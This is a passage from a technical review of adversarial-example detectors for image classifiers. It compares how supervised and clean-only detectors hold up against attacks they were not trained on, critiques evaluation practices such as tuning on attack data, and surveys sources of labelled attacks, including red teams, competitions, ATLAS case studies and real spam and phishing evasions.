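| LID | 69.6% | 69.4% | 88.9% | 69.1% | 50.8% |

All three detectors score about 70% on most of the unseen attacks when each attack is scored separately. The rule lowers NSS's score by about 4 points and the other two detectors' scores by at least 18, which suggests that NSS tends to miss the same images whatever the attack's objective. These drops are approximate because each column covers different images. At the largest L1 budget, for example, the cross-entropy attack fooled the classifier on 95% of images and the Fisher-Rao attack on 54%.

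Four other attacks each ran alone, so the rule has no effect on them either. One is HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses the classifier's decisions to estimate which way to change the input.

| Test attack | NSS | Kernel density and uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 57.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 56.4% | 53.0% | 61.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 66.1% | 67.3% | 72.2% |
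| Spatial transformation | 88.5% | 65.4% | 88.0% |

These results don't show how much the detectors lost by not knowing the attack, because Granese and colleagues trained no detectors on these attacks for comparison. Some detectors did poorly even when the attacks had the same L-infinity budget as the training attack. In one such group, with the cross-entropy objective, the detectors had to catch only three closely related attacks, PGD, FGSM and BIM. NSS scored 88.5%, but LID scored 55.5% and kernel density 52.8%. The low MEAD averages for LID and kernel density are therefore weak evidence about the effect of unseen attacks.

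### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Many recent detectors build on large pretrained models, and their cross-attack scores are much higher, partly because they are often tested on attacks closely related to the training attack.

In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a small add-on network and a few prompt vectors. The detector is supervised because it trains on labelled adversarial examples, although the paper presents it as anomaly detection. The paper's main strength as evidence is that they trained detectors on each of eight attacks on face photographs and tested every detector against all eight.

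Six of these attacks are closely related: FGSM, BIM, PGD, FGSM with a random start, and versions with momentum or random resizing. TIFGSM also follows the gradient but smooths it first. TIPIM comes from work on hiding people's identities from face-recognition systems. The paper scores detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the clean and adversarial classes. F1 combines precision, the share of inputs labeled as a class that belong to it, with recall, the share of that class that is labeled correctly. The cells below exclude tests on the training attack.

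| Trained on | Tested on the group of six | Tested on TIFGSM | Tested on TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six | 98.25–99.76% | 94.44–98.45% | 84.39–94.11% |
| TIFGSM | 94.06–94.84% | | 96.69% |
| TIPIM | 91.89–95.80% | 97.53% | |

Detectors transfer almost perfectly among the six attacks, but the attacks are so similar for detection purposes that they are almost one attack with six settings. The lowest score was 84.39%, for the detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM. A detector trained on TIPIM reached 98.12%.

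That gap is less serious than it looks. Accuracy in the same test was 94.47%, and the two figures together are consistent with a test set that was only about 7% clean and a detector that missed about 6% of TIPIM images. Although a few thousand missed attacks are a small share of the adversarial class, they are numerous relative to the clean class and lower its F1.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far, whose detector reads a model's responses to a fixed list of text prompts, offer a wider range of attacks. They trained on PGD and report attack-aware scores for comparison, over nine combinations of dataset and image encoder. The average falls in AUROC were small:

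| Test attack | Average fall after training on PGD | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 1.6 points | 6.3 points |
| MI-FGSM | 2.8 points | 6.1 points |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.7 points | 9.2 points |
| Flow | 6.8 points | 9.6 points |

The loss was mostly larger for attacks that have less in common with PGD. It was largest for Flow, which warps the image, and smallest for AutoAttack. AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks, but the first is a version of PGD and usually succeeds against an undefended classifier, so most of the AutoAttack examples here were probably PGD examples.

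A drop of a few points in AUROC matters more when the score starts near 100%. For Flow, the average AUROC fell from 99.6% to 92.8%, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose about 18-fold, from 0.4% to 7.2%.

Some cross-attack scores are also high because the test attacks are easy to detect. In 10 of the 36 cross-attack tests, the model's highest class probability, which needs no detector training, beat the detector trained on PGD. Eight of the ten were on Tiny-ImageNet. On STL-10, another dataset of photographs, the detector scored higher in every test, by as much as 34 points on Carlini-Wagner examples. The STL-10 results are therefore better evidence that training on PGD helps the detector recognize other attacks.

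NeuroTrace, from Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, has the highest scores. Trained on white-box attacks, it had AUROCs of 99.78% to 100% on three black-box attacks, and training on the black-box attacks gave 99.89% to 100% on the white-box ones. These scores do not show that it is nearly immune to new attacks. Each detector trained on a group of attacks, which gives it more variety than a single attack would. Of the three black-box attacks, SPSA follows an estimated gradient and SIT follows gradients computed on a substitute network, so only Square Attack searches in a truly different way. The budget of up to 76 brightness levels is also very large.

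The test was apparently also small. A detector that catches 30 out of 30 attacks could still miss nearly 10% in the long run. The result is encouraging and worth repeating with a few thousand images at a budget of 8 levels.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* reports a less encouraging result for attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its detector, SAEgis, adds a sparse autoencoder to one layer of the model. The autoencoder represents the layer's activations using a small number of active features out of 32,768. SAEgis selects the 256 features that respond most strongly to known attacks compared with clean images, and flags any image that activates too many of them.

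These features were chosen using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested on two stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Detection degraded badly with features from the layer that passes visual information to the language model. A simpler baseline, which checks whether an image's activations are closer to the average for clean images or for adversarial ones, caught almost none of the new attacks on one dataset. SAEgis still worked well with features from the first block of the vision encoder, which responds to textures and edges.

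The layer that failed was the paper's default. It had been among the best of nine in an earlier comparison, but that comparison changed only the dataset, not the attack, and so did not reveal the failure. The comparison and the choice of 256 features both used FOA-Attack, so the later test on FOA-Attack is not fully attack-agnostic. The M-Attack test comes closer. However, all three attacks compute their changes on substitute models and rely on those changes transferring to the target, so the mechanism stays much the same even in the M-Attack test.

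### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

Detectors transfer better between attacks that share a mechanism, as the six gradient attacks on faces show, but a shared mechanism does not reliably predict transfer. BIM is the attack most closely related to FGSM, yet it produced the worst reversal in Lee and colleagues' results. Rotating and shifting an image has nothing in common with PGD, yet NSS and LID trained on PGD scored 88% on it. Detectors respond to the traces an attack leaves, and unrelated attacks can leave similar ones. Rotation, for example, makes the software interpolate between pixels and can leave blank corners, which may disturb the same statistics as added noise.

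The norm seems to matter less than the size of the change. Granese and colleagues' detectors trained on an L-infinity attack, but some of their best scores were on L2 attacks with large budgets. These are the AUROCs for PGD in the L2 norm with the cross-entropy objective:

| L2 budget | NSS | Kernel density and uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.9% | 54.2% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 66.8% | 66.1% |
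| 1 | 84.4% | 94.4% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 96.3% |

The training attack's budget corresponds to an L2 distance of up to 1.7, so the L2 attacks the detectors did best on were about the size they had trained on. The detectors did little better than guessing on attacks a seventh as large. The training attack measures up to 96 in L1 distance, while the L1 test attacks went no higher than 40. Much of the apparent poor transfer to the L1 norm may therefore be poor transfer to smaller changes. Some of it may not be a transfer problem, since small changes are harder to detect even for a defender who trained on them.

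In the face experiments, larger perturbations helped a detector transfer to one attack but not to another. Zhang and colleagues repeated their grid with a budget of 10 brightness levels instead of 5, for both training and testing. The detector trained on FGSM improved from 84.39% to 98.76% on TIPIM, which removed nearly all of that gap. On TIFGSM it fell slightly, from 94.44% to 93.87%; a stronger attack doesn't help a detector that has learned the wrong pattern.

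In the model with the angle θ, a larger change raises the score when θ is below 90°, has no effect at 90°, and lowers the score above 90°. The angle depends as much on the features as on the attack, because the same two attacks can move one set of features in the same direction and another set in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, BIM reversed the signal for kernel density and confidence, but the Mahalanobis detector lost less than a point on the same networks and images.

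NSS, the steadiest of the three supervised detectors under MEAD, also had a reversal. Its AUROC was 9.4% in the L-infinity group that adds Square Attack, at a budget of about 32 brightness levels. The worst-case rule can't explain a score that low, since guessing would give 20% with four successful attacks. The score was identical for all four objectives, which suggests that Square Attack was responsible, because it is the only attack in the group that doesn't change with the objective. NSS was trained on the fine noise of PGD, and it apparently scored images with Square Attack's flat coloured squares as unusually natural.

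## Can a detector work without any adversarial examples?

A detector that never trains on an attack can't learn a false pattern from it, as the kernel density detector did when training on FGSM made it rate BIM examples as unusually clean. But its designers have to guess in advance how attacked images will differ from clean ones. Published clean-only detectors often score above 90%, but they tend to be weaker against attacks that make very small changes. Several also scored higher partly because researchers used adversarial examples to choose their settings.

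### Comparing predictions before and after a change

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on an image and a simplified copy, then flags the image if the two predictions differ too much. *Pulling Back the Curtain*, which tested it alongside six other older detectors, describes simplifying the image by using fewer brightness levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. Simplifying usually preserves the subject of a photograph but can disrupt an attack, which depends on a precise pattern of small changes.

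Suppose the detector rounds 256 brightness levels to 16, spaced 17 apart. An attack that shifts a pixel by 8 levels leaves the rounded value unchanged about 53% of the time and moves it by 17 levels the other 47%. The average change is still 8 levels, so rounding makes the attacker's perturbation coarser and more random without shrinking it.

Feature squeezing's results depended heavily on the classifier. Its F1, averaged over three datasets and six attack settings, was 94.8% with a vision transformer (ViT), 79.5% with ResNet-50 and 49.6% with VGG-16. With VGG-16, larger perturbations were often harder to detect. On photographs of mammals, F1 for the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 47.1% at a perturbation budget of 8 levels to 11.2% at 16, plausibly because the stronger attack pushed images so far into the wrong class that simplifying them didn't restore the correct class.

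The lowest of these scores are suspect. The paper says that it chose the threshold with the highest F1 in every test. If half the test images are adversarial, flagging every image gives an F1 of 66.7%, so the best threshold can't score lower than that. The paper's table contains many lower scores, including 13 zeros for other detectors, so the search evidently missed some thresholds. Raising every score below 66.7% to that level would lift feature squeezing's overall average from 74.6% to 81.5%.

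### Agreement across random subspaces

Drenkow and colleagues look for inconsistency in the classifier's activations instead of its predictions. Their detector works as follows:

1. Average the activations of clean images from each class at a chosen layer. This average is the class's prototype.
2. Draw a set of random matrices, each of which projects activations into a space with far fewer dimensions.
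3. Project the test image and all the prototypes with each matrix, and record which prototype is nearest.
4. Flag the image if too few of the subspaces agree on the most common answer.

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so an image that lies much closer to one prototype than to any other should get the same answer in almost every subspace. If two prototypes lie in perpendicular directions from the image and the second is twice as far away as the first, the second becomes the nearer one in only 2% of 10-dimensional subspaces. If it is just 10% further away, this happens in 38%. An attack that leaves an image between two classes therefore makes many subspaces disagree.

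The same reasoning suggests that the detector could miss an attack that continues after the label has changed. Such an attack could move the image close to the wrong prototype, and the subspaces would then agree on the wrong class.

Drenkow and colleagues report AUROCs between 92% and 98% for their detector, compared with 30% to 79% for competing detectors, over attacks that include FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The competitors included versions of LID and the Mahalanobis detector refitted without attack data. The comparison also used small calibration sets, with about 400 clean images per dataset for their own detector. That is enough to estimate class averages but very few for the covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis detector needs.

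### Small variances and curved losses

Cheng and colleagues' detector combines two signals, one from the pixels and one from the classifier. For the pixel signal, it uses principal component analysis and keeps the 32 directions with the least variance, whereas most applications keep those with the most.

Let λ be the variance of clean images along one direction and Δx the perturbation. If the perturbation is independent of the image, the variance of attacked images along that direction is at most λ + ‖Δx‖², and its ratio to the clean variance is at most

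> 1 + ‖Δx‖² / λ

A smaller λ allows a larger ratio. On CIFAR-10, changing every colour value by 8 levels gives ‖Δx‖² ≈ 3.02. If that change were spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, each would gain about 0.001 in variance. This would raise a variance of 1 by 0.1%, but would make a variance of 0.0001 almost 11 times as large.

The second signal is the curvature of the classifier's loss around the image. The Hessian matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how its slope changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix has about 9.4 million entries (3,072 × 3,072), so Cheng and colleagues approximate it and add up the absolute values to get one number. They repeat this at 12 inner layers.

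The approximation doesn't require the true label, because the curvature at the classifier's output depends only on its class probabilities. With two classes, this curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. That product is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. An attack that leaves the classifier undecided should therefore raise this part of the curvature, while one that makes it very confident should lower it. A detector that flags both unusually high and unusually low values can use either effect.

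Together the signals give 45 numbers per image. Cheng and colleagues fit a density estimate to these numbers on clean images and flag inputs in regions of low density. The AUROCs were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 94.3% | 81.6% | 97.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.6% | 73.3% | 91.7% |
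| SparseFool (changes few pixels) | 98.6% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| OnePixel (changes one pixel) | 82.5% | 82.0% | 94.6% |
| AutoAttack | 98.9% | 90.8% | 99.4% |
| Average | 94.9% | 89.7% | 94.6% |

Cheng and colleagues speculate that AutoAttack was easy to detect because a combination of attacks leaves more traces. A simpler explanation is that its budget was 0.3, almost ten times that of PGD. The three closely related gradient attacks also account for three of the eight results in each average.

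Both signals contribute. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.5% with the low-variance directions alone and 86.0% with curvature alone.

### Joint tests across layers

An attacked image may look only slightly odd at each layer of the classifier but clearly abnormal when the evidence from the layers is combined. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into a statistical test in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*.

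At each layer, they find the image's k nearest neighbours among clean reference images and count how many belong to each class. They compare these counts kᵢ with the typical proportions πᵢ for clean images that the classifier gives the same label:

> T = Σ kᵢ · ln(kᵢ / (k · πᵢ)), summed over the classes i

Suppose the neighbours of images labelled "cat" are typically 90% cats and 10% dogs. An image with nine cats and one dog among its ten nearest neighbours then has T = 0, while an image with five of each has T = 5.1.

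The next step converts T into a p-value, the share of clean images with a value at least as high. Fisher's method then multiplies the p-values from all layers. For example, p-values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02 multiply to 0.0001. Three independent layers would produce a product that small for only about 0.5% of clean images. Layers of one network are not independent, so this figure isn't exact, but running clean images through the whole procedure still gives an accurate threshold.

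Raghuram and colleagues also make use of the fact that an attacked image started out in another class. They repeat the test for every class the image might truly belong to, and compute

> score = ln(highest combined p-value among the other classes / combined p-value for the predicted class)

A high score means the image is unusual for its predicted label but ordinary for a different one. Testing both classes rather than the predicted class alone raised average precision by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points in four tests. Average precision summarises the share of flagged inputs that are truly adversarial as the threshold falls. On CIFAR-10, the detector's average precision was 96.6% for Carlini-Wagner and 77.1% for PGD with a budget of one brightness level.

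### Refined features, text prompts and batches

*Pulling Back the Curtain* proposes U-CAN, a detector that makes the classifier's features easier for existing detectors to use. U-CAN attaches a small network to each chosen layer and trains it on clean images to pull members of the same class together and push different classes apart. An attacked image that moves from one class towards another should then be easier to spot in the gap between them.

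Tests of U-CAN used CIFAR-10, mammal photographs and six ImageNet classes, with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack as the attacks. Adding U-CAN to an older detector, deep neural rejection, raised the average F1 from 78.3% to 90.1%. Most of that gain came from ViT, where the older detector averaged 66.8%, about the score from flagging every input, and the combination averaged 96.1%. On the ImageNet classes with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, adding U-CAN made the older detector worse.

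U-CAN's lead over the best rival was also small. That rival, an autoencoder trained on clean images, checks how well it can reconstruct an input and whether the classifier's prediction stays the same after reconstruction. It averaged 88.9% and beat U-CAN in 31 of the 54 tests, but did much worse in some of the others.

A4D, the detector from *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, needs no access to the classifier. It uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches ten descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It finds the combination of these ten similarities that varies most across 200 clean images and uses it as the score. Its AUROCs with four classifiers ranged from 95.4% to 99.7% for PGD and from 93.6% to 98.2% for Square Attack. They were lower for Carlini-Wagner (62.8% to 86.3%) and DeepFool (63.5% to 85.6%).

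The paper convincingly attributes this gap to CLIP's sensitivity to added noise. The gradient attacks resemble such noise, but Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool make changes that look less like noise because they follow edges already in the image.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of inputs differs from a set of clean reference images. It combines two measures. The first compares how widely the classifier's features spread in each set. The second adds random noise to each image and compares how its features respond.

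A permutation test sets the threshold. The detector pools the batch with the reference images, shuffles them into two new sets many times, and recomputes the combined measure each time. It raises an alarm if the real batch and the reference set differ more than the two sets do in about 95% of the shuffles. The procedure guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% per clean batch without using any attack data.

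With PGD at a budget of 4 levels on CIFAR-10, USAD flagged essentially every batch of ten attacked images. An older batch test, SAMMD, flagged 29%. Detection is harder when clean images dilute the batch:

| Attacked images in a batch of 50 | SAMMD | USAD | USAD's feature-spread measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 30 | 34.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 19.6% | 90.0% | 99.8% |
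| 10 | 5.2% | 35.0% | 77.8% |
| 0 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

With 10 attacked images, adding the second measure more than halved the detection rate, but it was more useful against attackers who tried to evade the test. USAD caught 81.8% of ten-image batches from these attackers, compared with 18.6% for feature spread alone.

These rates are not comparable with those of detectors that judge one image at a time. A service that receives a million images a day would run 20,000 batches of 50, and a 5% false alarm rate would allow up to 1,000 false alarms. If 1,000 attacked images were spread evenly through the day, about one batch in 20 would contain a single attacked image, which is far too few for this test to detect. Batch testing suits attacks that arrive in bursts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can also flag harmless changes. For example, the features of a batch of ordinary photographs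 that all show ships would probably vary unusually little.

### How attack knowledge gets in

Attack data influenced different choices in different detectors:

| Detector | Set with clean images | Chosen with the help of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Low-variance directions and density estimate | Number of directions and layers |
| U-CAN | Added networks and choice of layers | A separate threshold for each attack |
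| A4D | Scaling and combination of the similarities | The ten descriptions and the method of combining them |
| Raghuram and colleagues | Number of neighbours, feature dimensions and threshold | No settings of their own detector |

*Pulling Back the Curtain* chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each combination of detector, attack, budget, classifier and dataset. A real defender would have to use one threshold for all incoming inputs.

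Tuning the threshold to each attack inflates F1 most on the attacks a detector handles worst. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a weak attack shifts the mean to 1. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a threshold set for 5% false positives gives an F1 of 39.6%. The best threshold for this attack gives 71.9%, but it flags 54% of clean images. For a strong attack that shifts the mean to 4, the 5% threshold and the best threshold both give an F1 of about 97% to 98%.

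Cheng and colleagues chose their feature sizes by the average AUROC over all eight test attacks. This probably had little effect on their results, because increasing the number of low-variance directions from 16 to 32 added one point and doubling it again added nothing. They also searched over the density estimator's settings and reported the best performance, which could matter more.

A4D's descriptions are a more serious problem because the researchers selected them by hand according to how well they worked on a validation set. "An image with noise" made the final list, but "A noisy image" could barely separate clean from attacked images. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the meaning of the words, so the choice required adversarial examples. The paper also used clean and attacked validation images to compare four ways of combining the similarities. The best method's validation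 scores are identical to the main results for the same classifier on all seven attacks, which suggests that the researchers chose and tested the method on the same images. The second-best method scored only 0.9 points lower, so this choice added little.

Attack data can also enter through settings that seem minor. In their unknown-attack test, Lee and colleagues used FGSM examples to set only the layer weights and the pixel shift, but the detector was still supervised. Later papers sometimes call such a detector agnostic. The A4D paper compares an "attack-aware" Mahalanobis detector with an "attack-agnostic" one, and the two have identical FGSM scores for all four classifiers, so the second was almost certainly tuned on FGSM. With ResNet-34, the second detector's AUROC on PGD was 13.1%, compared with 91.5% for the version tuned on PGD. Those few settings were enough to make the detector rank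 most pairs of clean and PGD inputs in the wrong order.

A strict clean-only protocol would forbid:

- choosing a threshold, layer, transformation, text prompt or any other setting by its performance on adversarial examples;
- deciding from attacked images whether high or low scores are suspicious;
- running several versions on the test attacks and reporting the best;
- redesigning the detector after seeing those results and testing it on the same attacks again.

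The second rule matters for A4D because principal component analysis finds a direction but doesn't determine which end of it is suspicious. The designers would have to decide that in advance, for example by treating closer matches to the descriptions of damage as more suspicious.

Raghuram and colleagues come closest to this standard. They set the number of neighbours with a fixed formula, k = n^0.4 rounded up, which gives 37 for 8,000 reference images. They chose feature dimensions by how well neighbours predicted the class of clean images. They report making only one such choice by detection performance, and it helped a competing method, Trust, for which they used the layer that detected attacks best.

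No protocol can remove the influence of what researchers already know about attacks. Zhou and colleagues chose to measure feature spread partly because they had seen that it separated attacked from clean batches. A reasonable compromise is to name the attacks used during development, freeze the detector, and run it once on attacks from other families.

### Clean-only and supervised detectors on the same attacks

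Raghuram and colleagues trained supervised Mahalanobis and LID detectors on Carlini-Wagner examples and tested them on PGD examples. They compared these with their own detector, which uses only clean examples. On CIFAR-10, their detector and the Mahalanobis detector tied for first. On SVHN, their detector was best, and on MNIST one version of it tied for first with Trust, which also uses only clean examples. LID did poorly on all three datasets.

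The reverse test, from PGD to Carlini-Wagner, favoured clean-only detectors more clearly. Neither supervised detector did well. Odds, a clean-only method, was best on CIFAR-10 and Raghuram and colleagues' detector was second, and the two swapped places on SVHN. Odds adds noise to an image and measures how the balance between pairs of classes shifts. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that this suits it to detecting Carlini-Wagner, which works by changing that balance. Avoiding attack data was not enough on its own, since deep k-nearest neighbours, another clean-only detector, did poorly in the same test.

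These results don't measure how much worse the supervised detectors do on a new attack. In the paper's main experiments, they were trained and tested on the same attack, and the clean-only detector still outperformed them in almost all cases, possibly just because it uses better features.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. They trained supervised detectors on attacks against VGG-16 and tested them on images altered to fool a different network, ResNet-18. Their clean-only detector averaged 91.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.2% for supervised Mahalanobis and 71.7% for LID. Training and testing used the same attack algorithms, so only the network was new. When they instead compared supervised and clean-only detectors on the same features, and trained the supervised ones on the test attack, the supervised detectors did better with all three sets of features, though only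 slightly better with Cheng and colleagues' own.

The A4D paper allows the most direct comparison, because it includes both an attack-aware and an FGSM-tuned Mahalanobis detector. The table averages AUROCs over PGD, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Square Attack.

| Classifier | A4D | Mahalanobis tuned on each test attack | Mahalanobis apparently tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 89.7% | 74.5% | 64.3% |
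| ResNet-34 | 92.4% | 75.1% | 30.2% |
| DeiT-Small | 89.9% | 64.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 80.6% | 87.3% | 80.8% |

A4D did far better than the FGSM-tuned detector with three classifiers and about equally well with the fourth. Much of its advantage over the attack-aware version in the first three rows must come from CLIP's features or from a weak supervised baseline, because the attack-aware version was already tuned on the right attack. The Mahalanobis features worked well enough for attack examples to give a clear advantage only with ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the supervised detector lost that advantage when it was tuned on FGSM instead.

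## Where could a defender get labelled adversarial examples?

A defender can easily make labelled adversarial examples by running published attacks on their own classifier. They can also ask other people to attack it, reuse published examples, search production logs or set up decoy systems. Examples from real attackers are much harder to get. Researchers have documented few, and most of those are crude, visible edits, unlike the small computed changes in most detector experiments.

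### Attacking one's own classifier

A defender can run attacks from a free software library, such as Foolbox or torchattacks, on clean images and keep the results that change the classifier's answer. These labels are very reliable because the defender made each change and can check its effect.

Generating the examples mainly takes computing time, which varies widely between attacks. PGD with 10 steps computes the gradient 10 times per image, or 100,000 times for 10,000 images. A Carlini-Wagner attack that tries nine values of its weight c, with 1,000 steps for each, needs 90 million gradient computations for the same images. The defender also has to repeat the work whenever the classifier changes.

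The libraries contain only published attacks, and defenders usually run these attacks with full access to the classifier. Real attackers rarely have that access, so they may compute the attack on a substitute network. LID missed nearly all the PGD examples that Aldahdooh and colleagues made this way, so a careful defender would include examples computed on several substitutes.

Attacks that work in a laboratory may also fail against a real service. Published black-box attacks have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found them less effective against commercial cloud services. One obstacle is that a classifier is often only part of a larger system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The first layers block attacks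 at scale, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the end. A detector placed beside that model would mostly face attacks that had already passed the earlier layers, and a software library can't reproduce that mix of attacks.

### Red teams and competitions

A red team is a group with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It labels examples using its records of what it altered and whether the system then made a mistake. The research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. Guidance on red teams added to ATLAS in July 2026 recommends recording all attack activity and, where appropriate, turning confirmed failures into evaluation datasets and detection rules.

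ATLAS also describes past exercises, including one in which a team from the security company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detectors without direct access to the model. The team worked out which features the product extracts from each file, trained a substitute model on the detector's outputs, and used the substitute's gradients to alter malware files. Most of the altered files evaded the real detector.

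Red teams need skilled people, so finding each new kind of attack is expensive, but producing more examples of it can be easy. Researchers at another security company, Skylight, found one string of characters that hid malware from Cylance's detector when they added it to the end of a file. A defender could use that string to make thousands of labelled examples, but they would all show the same attack.

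Competitions bring in a wider range of attackers. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues have published about 500 megabytes of the submissions, which other defenders can reuse.

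Contest rules influence which attacks people send. The winning team submitted its solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so a real attacker in a hurry might have preferred the third-placed team's approach. A phishing page also has to deceive people, which a count of queries doesn't measure. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang argue that research has mostly neglected this requirement. They ran two studies with 470 participants of how people perceive phishing pages altered to evade detectors.

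### Published datasets and examples made for another network

A defender can download someone else's adversarial examples with almost no effort. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) trained a detector largely on images from an earlier study of human perception. That study used photographs altered by seven kinds of attack at three strengths. Participants saw each clean image beside its altered copy for two seconds and said whether the two looked the same.

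Moayeri and Feizi also found that the clean and adversarial training images don't have to be matched pairs. This helps a defender who finds an altered image in a log, because the original is usually missing.

A published label holds only for the classifier that the attack fooled. An altered image that doesn't fool the defender's own classifier is a failed attack on that classifier. The defender can find these failures by running every downloaded image through the classifier, but the remaining examples may still not be typical of attacks on it.

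Some datasets are specific to one network by design. Ben Hmida and Khan's dataset stores graphs of a classifier's activity instead of images, and each file records the classifier and the attack. The graphs are useful for studying that classifier but can't train a detector for a different one. A graph for a CIFAR-10 image takes up 0.5 to 2 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes for the image itself. Other defenders can use the published code to build graphs for their own networks, but they would first need adversarial inputs for those networks.

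*GraphRectify* studies what happens to a detector when its owner replaces the classifier. The detector turns the classifier's features at four stages into four vectors, and a graph network processes the relationships between the vectors. After the replacement, GraphRectify keeps the graph network and retrains only the layers that translate the new classifier's features. It also runs the old classifier on each image and uses the old features to guide small corrections to the new ones.

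| Detector for the new classifier | Average AUROC | AUROC with 1% of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector, reused unchanged | 29.9% | Uses no new data |
| New detector, trained from scratch | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Old detector, adapted by GraphRectify | 87.7% | 76.4% |

Simple reuse would probably do better than 29.9% against an ordinary attack. The attacks in this test also tried to evade the detector, which can push the AUROC below 50%. In the tests that moved the detector to MobileNetV2, the layers that translate features had random, untrained weights, and the AUROC was only 14.1%, compared with 44.4% for the move from ResNet-18 to the closely related ResNet-34.

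GraphRectify still needs new labelled examples, because it adapts the detector using PGD attacks on the new classifier. Once there are enough examples, it makes better use of them, but the defender has to keep running the old classifier alongside the new one.

### Evidence from real attacks

There is very little public evidence of what attackers send. In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, 17 of the first 24 case studies are exercises and 7 are incidents. In these cases, everyone who computed a change to fool a classifier was a researcher or a member of a security team.

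In two of the incidents, fraudsters got past a face-recognition check. In one of them, two people in China hijacked a camera feed to get into a tax system, then collected $77 million with fake invoices. MITRE's fact sheet calls this an "adversarial attack", but the case study doesn't mention any computed perturbation.

In the other, a man put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the same wigs in the selfies that the verification service ID.me compared with the licences. The face matching was arguably correct, since both pictures showed the same man. Neither case would give a defender training examples for a detector of small perturbations.

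*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from ATLAS and raised a related objection. Academics had carried out some of the supposedly real-world attacks without malice, sometimes against production systems, and it was unclear who would want to do the same in real life. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) has since reported more than 20 new case studies and monthly updates, but it highlights threats to AI agents and language models.

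Apruzzese and colleagues searched another public collection, the AI Incident Database, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which the company sent to experts for review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades.

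Their title states that real attackers don't compute gradients, but they concede at the end, "We cannot prove it (yet)." In their talk *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML* (2023), Anderson and Roundy, two members of the same team, list 11 tactics that phishers use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is still no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade network intrusion detection in the real world, and considers simple changes that require no knowledge of the model more practical.

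The most detailed evidence about images comes from Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*. They studied pornographic advertisements that spammers had altered to get past automatic filters on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. They downloaded 4,042,698 images in 2018 and searched them as follows:

1. Keep images that contain text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to give a contact.
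2. Find the people in each image.
3. Run an explicit-content classifier on each person separately, which reduces the effect of noise elsewhere in the image.
4. Run four existing filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, on the images flagged in step 3, and keep those that at least one filter misses.

The search found 4,353 altered images, and 35.6% of them got past all four filters. Many combined several techniques:

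| Technique | Share of altered images |
|---|---|
| Adding noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the image | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changing colours | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture | 3.0% |
| Making the image transparent and overlaying it | 1.0% |

These edits are easy to see, and they don't need to be subtle because the viewer only has to recognise the subject and read the contact details. A detector trained on PGD examples with a budget of 8 brightness levels would have learned from very different images.

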